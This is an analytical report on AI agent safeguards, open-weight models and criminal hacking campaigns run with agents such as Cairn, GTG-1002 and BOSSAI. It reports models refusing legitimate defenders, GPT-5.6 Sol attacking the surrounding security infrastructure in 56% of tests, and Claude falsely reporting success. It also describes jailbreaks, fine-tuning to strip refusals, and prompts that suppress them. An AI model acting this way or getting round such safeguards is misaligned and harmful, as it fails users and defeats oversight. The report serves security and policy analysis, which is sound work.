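Vetting can also take the place of monitoring. Mythos models normally require 30 days of data retention, but some approved customers who already had a no-retention contract can keep those terms for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic's new monitoring system is available. These customers have the version with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic keeps less of a record of what they do with it. The arrangement makes sense only if the vetting is good and nobody steals an approved customer's account.

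Safeguards against attackers can also slow down defenders outside these programmes. Many of these defenders met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Happe and colleagues report that Hugging Face wanted to investigate with one of Anthropic's Opus models, but the model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

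Developers change what their safeguards block as they learn. tbreak reports that Fable 5.1, from late August, is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still not to produce exploits or carry out penetration tests, which are practice break-ins. Anthropic counted around 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session than with Fable 5. It still expected the classifiers to block some harmless work, and chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable.

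### Do refusals hold when the model can act?

Training a model to refuse in conversation may not prepare it for agent work. In a chat, a person usually asks for the harmful thing in words. A model running as an agent may instead see a series of small technical steps, each routine in another setting, along with long stretches of text from tools. Developers ran or commissioned most of the published tests relevant to this problem.

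OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which measure whether a model can be talked out of its refusals. This is a large improvement on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59%, but OpenAI chose the requests and doesn't say how many were agent tasks. Astra still failed on about one request in twelve, which is a lot for a safeguard that has to work alone, because someone running an automated agent can try many times.

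The results for Fable 5 look better, but they measure the weights and the classifiers together. An outside partner that Anthropic doesn't name found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-turn cyber requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Each of those tests was one message and one answer, which is closer to a chat than to an agent. Anthropic also reports that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on its tests of agentic hacking. On long agent tasks, outside testers found no universal jailbreak, which is a method that makes the model respond as if the safeguards weren't there. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

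Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes a narrower method that soon turned up. Amazon reported that researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit. That report prompted the export-control directive that suspended Fable 5 in June. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models. This may be true, and Fable 5.1 later allowed users to find vulnerabilities in source code anyway. But the report still showed that people could get past the safeguards, even though over 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak.

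Agents can also do harm that nobody requested. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents were running when the break-in happened. The tasks told the model to develop exploits, and the test measured how often it tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran both without its usual safeguards, so the difference comes from the models and not from classifiers. OpenAI doesn't report the rate in normal use.

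For an outsider's agent, that gap matters as much as Astra's score. If a builder swaps one model for the other, the agent's behaviour under pressure could change completely even though its scaffold stays the same. Happe and colleagues describe a related risk for people who publish security agents. An author may build in limits that hold for the current model, but a user or the provider may later swap in a stronger model that gets around them.

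None of these tests answers the question directly, because none compares how a model responds to the same harmful requests in a chat and when running as an agent. They suggest that the refusals trained into models have improved quickly but vary a lot from one model to another. Both companies still put classifiers and monitoring around their best models.

### How much control the API gives

Developers have a strong case that selling access over an API keeps them in control. They can change a safeguard for every builder at once. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier, no builder had to install anything. Developers can also give a security firm different limits from an anonymous customer. They can look for patterns over weeks and close accounts, as they have done with several criminal campaigns. Anthropic considers unbreakable safeguards probably impossible, and aims to make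 any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that it can catch the user before the method spreads.

Happe and colleagues link this approach to structured access, the idea that developers should offer dangerous capabilities through interfaces they can monitor and restrict. They are sceptical about how well it works. Developers' published abuse reports are evidence that they detect misuse, but also that criminals get some use out of the models first. The reports also omit campaigns that nobody noticed, so a long list could mean good monitoring or a great deal of abuse.

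A provider can act only on the requests it receives, so it has to guess at the rest of the task and the builder's purpose. This is a harder problem than any single jailbreak because better refusals don't fix it. Refusing more suspicious requests stops more attackers but also blocks more defenders. Customers it turns away can also try another company's model or an open one, as Hugging Face did for good reasons.

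How much this matters depends on the harm. API controls work best when the model's output is itself dangerous, such as a working exploit or help with a biological weapon, because the text the provider handles contains the evidence. Developers seem right to have put their strictest classifiers on these outputs. API controls work much less well against fraud, because a scam message to a pensioner about a missed delivery may look exactly like one from a real courier.

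## What changes when the agent runs on open weights?

A builder who runs open weights on their own machine is not subject to the classifiers, logging and account bans that a provider applies. How much that matters depends partly on how good a model one person can run.

### What fits on a laptop, a workstation or a server

A local agent's scaffold needs hardly any computing power. The model needs a lot of memory, because the computer has to hold all the parameters while it runs. The size follows from a simple rule:

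```
bytes of memory = parameters × bits per parameter / 8
```

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by 8 because a byte has eight bits. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for published weights, a model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB. People who run models at home often use a compressed copy that stores each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits, the same model takes 27 billion × 4 / 8 bytes, or 13.5 GB, which a good laptop can hold. A model with one trillion parameters still takes 500 GB at 4 bits.

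Real models need somewhat more memory, partly because some of their components compress badly. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B*, a guide from a company that makes software for running models at home, recommends planning for 17 to 19 GB to run that Alibaba model at 4 bits. In *Qwen3.8-27B-GPTQ-Int4*, the Hugging Face user bernhardbrieger shrank the same model from 55.56 GB to 19.54 GB on a PC with a 32 GB graphics card, keeping eleven groups of sensitive components at full precision. The computer also needs memory for the text the model has read so far, which takes up more room for an agent than for a chatbot because every tool result adds to it.

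The table applies the rule to some models from 2026. Raschka, in *Attention mechanism distribution*, lists the parameter counts of most of them.

| Machine | Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good laptop or one consumer graphics card | Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 13.5 GB |
| Good laptop or one consumer graphics card | Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 30 billion | 15 GB |
| Workstation with 96 GB or more | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | 125 billion | 62.5 GB |
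| Server with several data-centre graphics cards | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 744 billion | 372 GB |
| Server with several data-centre graphics cards | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |

The workstation model uses only about 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token, so it needs a lot of memory but not an especially fast processor.

The best models that run on a laptop now do well on tests of agent work, at least by their developers' own account. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.0 on Terminal Bench, where an agent does jobs by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest closed models of February 2026, scored 78.2. On SWE-bench Pro, where the agent fixes real software projects, the small model scored higher, 61.7 to 53.4. LM Studio, which makes an app for running models locally, relays Qwen's report that the model scored 84.3 on OSWorld-Verified,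 a test of operating a desktop computer, up from 63.9 for its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B.

Qwen3.8-27B looks much weaker in an independent comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In November 2026 Qwen3.8-27B scored 20, compared with 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the results Qwen chose to publish concern coding, which is easy to train for because programs can be tested automatically. A laptop agent may therefore be good at fixing a program and much worse at handling the hobbyist's email and appointments.

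A workstation model probably handles long tasks better than a laptop model, but a higher parameter count alone doesn't guarantee it. Meta's Muse Glimmer is slightly larger than Qwen3.8-27B but scored only 51.7 on Terminal Bench in Qwen's comparison.

The server models are the ones that compete with paid services. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. By contrast, they say nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025.

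### Who can still see the agent

A builder can run open weights on a home computer, on a rented cloud machine or through another company's API. The cloud or API company has some view of how the model is used, but no provider does when it runs on a home computer.

A builder who rents a machine installs both the model and the scaffold on it. The cloud company knows who pays, can see how hard the graphics cards are working and can shut the machine down after a complaint. But it doesn't normally read what its customers compute, and it has no classifier between the agent and the model. If the builder instead uses an open-weights model through a hosting company's API, that company can filter requests, log them or ban the builder, just as OpenAI can.

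Hosts differ in how much data they keep, though, and a builder can choose among them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that researchers who want to keep their test questions secret send them to outside hosts that retain no data. A criminal could use the same hosts to keep their own requests secret.

Once a builder has downloaded the weights, the developer also can't recall the model or force an update. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it.

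An open-weight model keeps its trained behaviour until someone changes it, and some of that behaviour protects the user. In agent hijacking, for example, instructions in an email or web page divert the agent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may resist this better than the other Chinese open models it tested, so a hobbyist has good reason to keep that training. The same assessment found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, so a criminal might not need to remove them.

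An agent running on open weights can still use parts of a familiar scaffold. Unsloth offers a command that starts Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex with a downloaded Qwen model. The user gets the agent loop that Anthropic or OpenAI wrote, without either company's classifiers.

The agent still has to go through outside companies to affect most things. It needs a mail account to send email and a means of payment to shop. The mail service can't inspect the model, but it can detect ten thousand similar messages leaving one account. This dependence limits spam and fraud more than malicious software, which an agent can write entirely on the builder's own computer.

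Hardware costs limit casual users more than determined ones, because a determined builder can rent a server for a few hours. Hosted open models are also cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

### How far open models trail closed ones

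Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes an index of general AI capability built from many benchmarks. On this index, the best open-weight model trailed the best model in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. For the 2026 figure, it calculated the gap for each day by finding the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day.

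The size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers defined "significantly." They recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. If they had required its score to be higher outright, the gap would have been six months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only hacking. It puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Opus 4.6 had in February.

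The seven-month figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11, then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, and they contain no defenders who might notice the attack. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their true ability is probably slightly higher.

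CAISI reached the same result for GLM-5.2's hacking skills, but stressed that the model remained significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two governments' institutes later tested Kimi K3 together on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged about 76%. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the American models, and its safeguards didn't block any of the attack work.

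The gap between open and closed models in hacking may have stopped narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, then the best open model for hacking, was six to seven months behind closed models. AISI had warned in July that its result didn't show whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The October finding is consistent with open models not having matched those jumps yet, but Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the comparison is loose.

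The newest estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in general ability is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time to count the days since a closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so an estimate made on a release date is smaller than an average over months.

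Press reports about Kimi K3.1 Pro gave differing views of the gap with frontier models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap had narrowed, partly because Kimi beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. One benchmark is weak evidence of a general trend. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of tighter US rules on renting advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. That projection depends on how much of Chinese developers' progress came from distillation, which several of them dispute.

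All of these estimates probably understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that leading labs don't always release their best models. The LessWrong analysis found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's index, the gap would be seven or eight months instead of four. But the analysis also mentions that outside hosts sometimes run open models badly, which makes them look worse than they are.

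For someone at home, the delay is longer, because the best open models need a server. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the world's best models within a year. Small models have improved quickly since then, so a criminal with one good PC may be less than a year behind on coding. Happe and colleagues describe a similar change in attack tools. Until recently, an agent needed a closed model from a leading company to break into systems by itself, but newer research suggests small local models can compete.

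AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses, before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. The difference between four months and eight matters a lot for this, because a bank might be able to replace a vulnerable system in eight months but not in four.

### No recall

The US order that suspended Fable 5 worked because Anthropic had kept the weights. The same order to Z.ai would not affect the copies of GLM-5.2 that other people already have. Those people could keep running the model, pass it on and store it offline, even if Z.ai deleted its own copy.

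A licence doesn't solve this, because the developer usually can't tell when someone is breaking it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

The safeguards inside the weights are also easy to lose. According to AISI, someone who has the weights can often easily reverse refusal training by training the model further on examples in which it complies with requests it used to refuse. Özcan and colleagues add that a company can weaken the refusals by accident when it trains a model further on its own harmless documents, and the usual tests may not reveal the change. The insurer could make its claims agent less safe this way without meaning to.

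Researchers have looked for safeguards that are hard to remove from open-weight models. Some train the model so that later attempts to restore a harmful skill fail or take much longer. Others leave dangerous material, such as detailed virology, out of the training data, so that there is less to restore. The second approach should work better for biology than for hacking, because breaking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. However, an agent with a search tool can look up facts its model never learned. AISI thinks that combining several methods could reduce the risk meaningfully but that no current approach guarantees safety.

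For now, the open models that score highest on hacking tests have weak safeguards to begin with. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got it to comply by asking again.

### Why people want open weights

Privacy is the most common practical reason to run an agent on open weights. A hobbyist whose agent reads all their email may not want a company to keep copies. Banks have the same concern. PYMNTS describes an Nvidia model that transcribes recorded phone calls on one graphics card, so a bank can keep its customers' recordings on its own premises.

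The permanence that makes releasing weights risky also helps honest builders. A start-up that has tuned its refund agent to one open model doesn't have to worry that the developer will change the model, raise the price or switch it off. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) extends this argument to governments. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. Grogan argues that no vendor can take the capability away from a government that holds the weights. The argument about independence is sound, but he also assumes that open models have reached the frontier, and the measurements above show that they haven't. A government that chose open weights would give up several months of progress.

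Some research also requires a model's weights, such as studying how the model represents a lie or whether training left it with hidden bad behavior. AISI says some of its own safety research depends on having them. A developer could give selected researchers private access instead of releasing the weights openly, but those researchers would then need the developer's permission to study its product.

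The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and had to reason from evidence in related fields, such as a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy. That estimate shows that sharing knowledge can have economic benefits, but not how much of them would be lost if developers withheld only their most dangerous models.

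### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The best-known defensive use of open weights came after an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI agents to read it.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first used leading models behind commercial APIs. The work required sending large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines.

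The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Because the model ran in-house, the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

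In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, went further, saying, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone’s permission." He argued that attackers already use agents without guardrails and that open models are the fastest way to give defenders the same abilities. His company's business is hosting open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The disclosure is more careful and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

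Vetted access might have solved the same problem for a team that already had it. But a company that discovers an intruder at the weekend can't wait for an application to be approved, and some companies will always be outside the programme. A company with a suitable server can use an open model without that delay. Hugging Face had such a server, but many hospitals and small firms don't.

The same model family has also shown how open weights help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and the code reveals the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. An attacker needs to succeed only once in the days before the update arrives, while the defenders have to get it to everyone.

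In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos makes a related objection to Delangue, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. On this view, equal access to a model still favours the side that can act on it faster. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that a well-equipped defender benefits from open weights, but it doesn't show that defenders in general gain more than attackers.

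### Releasing weights in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the choice between open and closed release with tiers, in which the evidence of a model's safety determines how openly the developer may share it. Developers would publish weights only with credible evidence that they can keep the risks in check, and would restrict or withhold a model when there is a credible threat of misuse. The researchers argue that one rule for all open models would make little sense, because some of the most downloaded text models are about 400 times larger than others, and a model for phones doesn't pose the same danger as one that needs a server.

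A company can also delay releasing a model's weights. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. A delay gives outside testers time to examine the model before its release becomes permanent, and defenders time to prepare. It doesn't necessarily make the model harmless, as Epoch's Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 show.

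The main weakness of voluntary tiers is that other developers can ignore them. Özcan and colleagues concede that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and they found no common standard for deciding. If Moonshot holds back a model and a competitor publishes an equal one a month later, Moonshot's restraint has gained only a month's delay. The delay may still be worthwhile when the whole gap is only four to seven months, but it puts the company that waits at a disadvantage.

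Tiers also depend on tests that can miss some of a model's abilities. People who download the model have years to find what a tester missed in weeks, and they can add better tools or further training. If the tests turn out to be wrong, a developer can still publish a model it withheld, but it can't take back one it published. This is the best reason to be cautious with the most capable models, and it hardly applies to small ones, whose abilities are already widely available.

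Delangue's objection about permission applies here too, because somebody has to judge the evidence and decide who gets access. A middle tier, in which vetted hospitals, security firms and researchers get the weights early, would partly answer this objection. But weights are files, so one leak from any of those organisations would amount to a full release.

Governments have done little to settle this. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet cover open ones.

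## What have criminals done with agents they assembled themselves?

Nearly all the detailed evidence about criminal agents concerns hacking. Since late 2025, security companies and model developers have described break-ins by agents that the attackers built from existing frameworks and other people's models. The best-documented case is a campaign against online shops in the autumn of 2026, because reporters checked part of the account with the victims.

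### The Cairn campaign

The attacker used Cairn, a free, open-source framework that coordinates several agents working on one problem. The operator gives it a starting point and a goal. Each agent posts its discoveries and next steps to a shared board, and the other agents build on those posts. The operator can add hints to the board but doesn't have to.

*Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) calls the Cairn framework a general problem-solving engine, though hacking was an early use. According to DEV.co's *Cairn*, it was first validated on autonomous penetration testing. Cairn's developer, le1xia0, wrote on X that they had neither designed nor intended it for attacks.

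Operators control Cairn through a web page, and some left theirs open to anyone. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found these open pages using services that index machines connected to the internet. More than 20 of them looked malicious, and on those he could read the attackers' instructions, targets and results while the agents were still working. He attributed 14 to a single Chinese-speaking operation, which Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, describes as the work of one hacker.

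The campaign began on 25 September. By mid-October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and succeeded at more than 100. Fagerland thinks the attacker wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems so they could make money from it later.

The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for other systems connected to it. They found one and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had taken control of its server. Fagerland told Reuters that he had assumed such agents would need at least some supervision.

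The agents seem to have handled the break-ins by themselves, but the hacker did some work in advance. A typical task described the targets as real shops with visitor numbers in a certain range, and said an automated test had confirmed that they took orders. Somebody had to build the system that found and checked these shops.

### What a break-in cost

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens. With the rounded counts, the arithmetic is simple:

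```
success rate     = 100 / 1,200    = about 8%
cost per attempt = $5,000 / 1,200 = about $4
cost per success = $5,000 / 100   = $50
```

NorForge's own averages are close to these. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), NorForge put the average cost of a task at about $5, including failures, and the average success rate across the groups it studied at about 10%. These averages also give a cost of about $50 per success, but they don't independently confirm the earlier figure because both calculations rely on Fagerland's estimates.

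The number of attempts is also slightly uncertain. Lowyat.NET's *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* attributes 1,139 of the 1,269 projects that NorForge tracked to the Chinese-speaking operation. With 1,139 attempts instead of 1,200, the success rate rises only to about 9%.

The break-ins required time more than money. A successful one typically took about 23 hours, so a hundred of them add up to 2,300 hours, or nearly 96 days of continuous work. The campaign had been running for about three weeks, so on average between four and five of the eventual successes must have been under way at any moment, alongside all the failures, which is more than a person working alone could have kept up.

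A cheap model probably made the method affordable. *The Middle Kingdom Moves*, a spring 2026 newsletter article from AI Central, reports that a long coding job cost $50–200 on Claude Opus 4.7 and $1.50–6 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro at a promotional price. If the same ratio of about 33 to 1 applied here, each attempt would have cost about $140 on the Claude model and each success about $1,700. This comparison is rough, because prices have since changed and a stronger model might have needed fewer attempts. But at $1,700 per success, attacking a thousand shops and failing at nine out of ten would make much less sense.

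TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the $50 figure is an estimate. It leaves out servers, the search for targets and the operator's time, and it doesn't measure what the hacker gained.

Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. It contacted several victims it had identified from the panels. Deere, a farm-equipment maker, said it had dealt with the incident and saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, a home-appliance maker, said the attack had reached only a separate site with product support information. Cummins, an engine manufacturer, was still investigating a report about a supplier's website. Two smaller businesses also confirmed break-ins, but the other companies on the list did not reply. The count of more than 100 therefore depends largely on what the panels recorded, and some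 entries could be minor or wrong.

### Which model did the work

Reuters reported that the campaign appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This more likely means one model and one scaffold than two models. The panels listed a component named "claudecode_deepseek-v4.1-flash", which Fagerland took to mean Claude Code running on DeepSeek's cheap V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek publishes instructions for this combination, according to AI Central. If Fagerland is right, the attacks used Anthropic's scaffold without its model or classifiers. This remains a guess, because an operator could have given that name to anything.

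It is also unclear whether the model ran on DeepSeek's servers, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of V4 Flash too. According to AI Central's *The Dark Horse Platform*, V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 142 GB, too much for an ordinary home computer. Someone attacking shops for $4 each seems more likely to have paid for access to the model than to have run it themselves. In that case, DeepSeek or another host received the agents' requests, though a provider sees only part of what an agent does.

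### Other attackers using Cairn

The attackers in a second Cairn campaign chose their victims much more carefully. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes findings by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, including chip suppliers, defence bodies and human rights groups. They gained access to or extracted data from 10 of them. Unit 42 judged with moderate confidence that the purpose was to collect intelligence for China.

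Ten out of 19 is a far higher success rate than one in twelve, but the attackers also put more resources into each target. They appear to have switched to a stronger DeepSeek model for targets that Flash had failed to breach. One task came with shared passwords that somebody had gathered beforehand. The agents mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, and Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume of attacks without making them more complex.

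In at least one exception, which Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, agents directed by Cairn exploited a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts.

Such attacks go beyond a few striking cases. By November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks, had responded to "numerous incidents" involving frameworks of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, according to *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026). CISA's statement is valuable because the agency doesn't sell security products, but it gave no count and did not say how much the agents did by themselves.

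Zorz also cites Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, who argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Roth says agents can now examine a small company's forgotten website just as closely. The shop campaign fits this argument well, since the attacker selected shops by country and traffic and let the agents look for weaknesses in each.

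### Spies, a telecom company and hijacked models

The case that first drew wide attention to hacking agents was espionage. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors, and it disclosed the campaign that November. The group had built a framework around Claude Code and used it against about thirty organisations, after misleading the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions in each intrusion. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

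GTG-1002 is unusual here because its attackers relied on a leading closed model, whose developer could detect them and close their accounts.

In autumn 2026, a more loosely supervised agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used the provider's data centres and cloud services. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Malbear Labs found that the agent ran on DeepSeek Flash in a custom framework. The operator chose a section of the network, put three machines off-limits and otherwise sent short messages such as "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement.

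Malbear recovered more than 70 session transcripts, which recorded no refusals from the agent, which had been given a long prompt designed to suppress them. The transcripts showed it extracting passwords and a healthcare organisation's account data. It also reported reaching millions of patient records, but an agent's own report of success isn't proof, as GTG-1002 found. Malbear's account doesn't establish whether Malbear checked the claim with any victim or whether the agent got into all 13 organisations.

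The operator of BOSSAI had much more trouble with refusals. BOSSAI was a group of 12 agents that one person in Taiwan ran against hundreds of organisations, including banks, universities and emergency services, in eleven countries. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, confirms breaches at universities and emergency services providers, with the theft of medical and personal data. Commercial models helped the operator build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses. Chinese open models refused as well, and some lectured the operator on the law.

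The operator therefore ran modified models locally, with their refusals removed. These models were weaker, and limited computing power held them back further. The agents produced a lot of unreliable output and made frequent mistakes. They also had instructions not to bother the operator, so nobody corrected them when they skipped a Honduran military base after deciding it was out of scope. Agents built by well-meaning people also cause accidents by misjudging their task, but here the mistake protected the base.

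BOSSAI is the best evidence among these cases that refusals hinder an attacker. The refusals didn't stop the campaign, but they pushed the operator onto worse models and slower machines. Refusals will hinder attackers less as the models that run on one person's hardware improve.

Other attackers avoid the cost of running a model and the risk of a ban by using somebody else's model. In summer 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. An attacker's agent sent it a full set of instructions for a model to carry out. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the instructions were to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for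 approval.

The agent looks for models that companies or hobbyists have left open to the internet, and for services connected to a company's paid account. The owner then pays for the attacker's tokens. If a provider notices the abuse and closes the account, the victim loses access and the attacker can move to another account. Symantec's decoy recorded more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were searches for open models or attempts to use stolen keys. They show wide interest in free access to models, but not that thousands of people were running hacking agents.

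Infosecurity Magazine notes that the decoy did not execute the agent's tools, so Symantec captured a detailed attack plan without seeing it work. This makes the case the weakest evidence of harm among the five.

| Case | Framework | Model | Human role | Outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn shop campaign, 2026 | Cairn, open source | Probably DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Claude Code | Set up the supply of targets and wrote a short goal | Over 100 of more than 1,200 sites breached; data theft unknown | A researcher found open control panels |
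| GTG-1002, 2025 | Custom framework around Claude Code | Claude | Chose targets and made key decisions | A small number of about 30 targets breached | The developer detected it on its own service |
| European telecom, 2026 | Custom | DeepSeek Flash | Set limits and sent brief messages | Break-in at the provider; wider claims unconfirmed | A security company found an open directory |
| BOSSAI, 2026 | 12 agents using open-source attack tools | Commercial models for building, modified local models for attacks | Built the system and left the agents alone | Confirmed breaches and theft of personal data | A security company examined the operator's infrastructure |
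| Symantec's agent, 2026 | Custom, with about 74 tools | Any model it could hijack | Set the goal in advance | No victims observed | A decoy service captured its instructions |

### How much the agents did alone

In another campaign, a Chinese-speaking attacker ran DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, an open-source framework, and gave it orders over the messaging service Telegram. The agent found targets and started attacks by itself, but Unit 42 traced the confirmed damage to the attacker's manual work, although headlines about these cases tend to present the agent as the hacker. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, gives the agent a larger role and also records that Western AI platforms refused the attacker's offensive tasks.

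The Cairn shop campaign is stronger evidence of autonomy, because Fagerland could watch the agents work from a short instruction to a reported break-in. Even there, the operator decided what to attack and what counted as success. With agents doing the rest, one operator no longer needs the hours or the staff to attack a thousand sites, although building the supply of targets still takes some skill.

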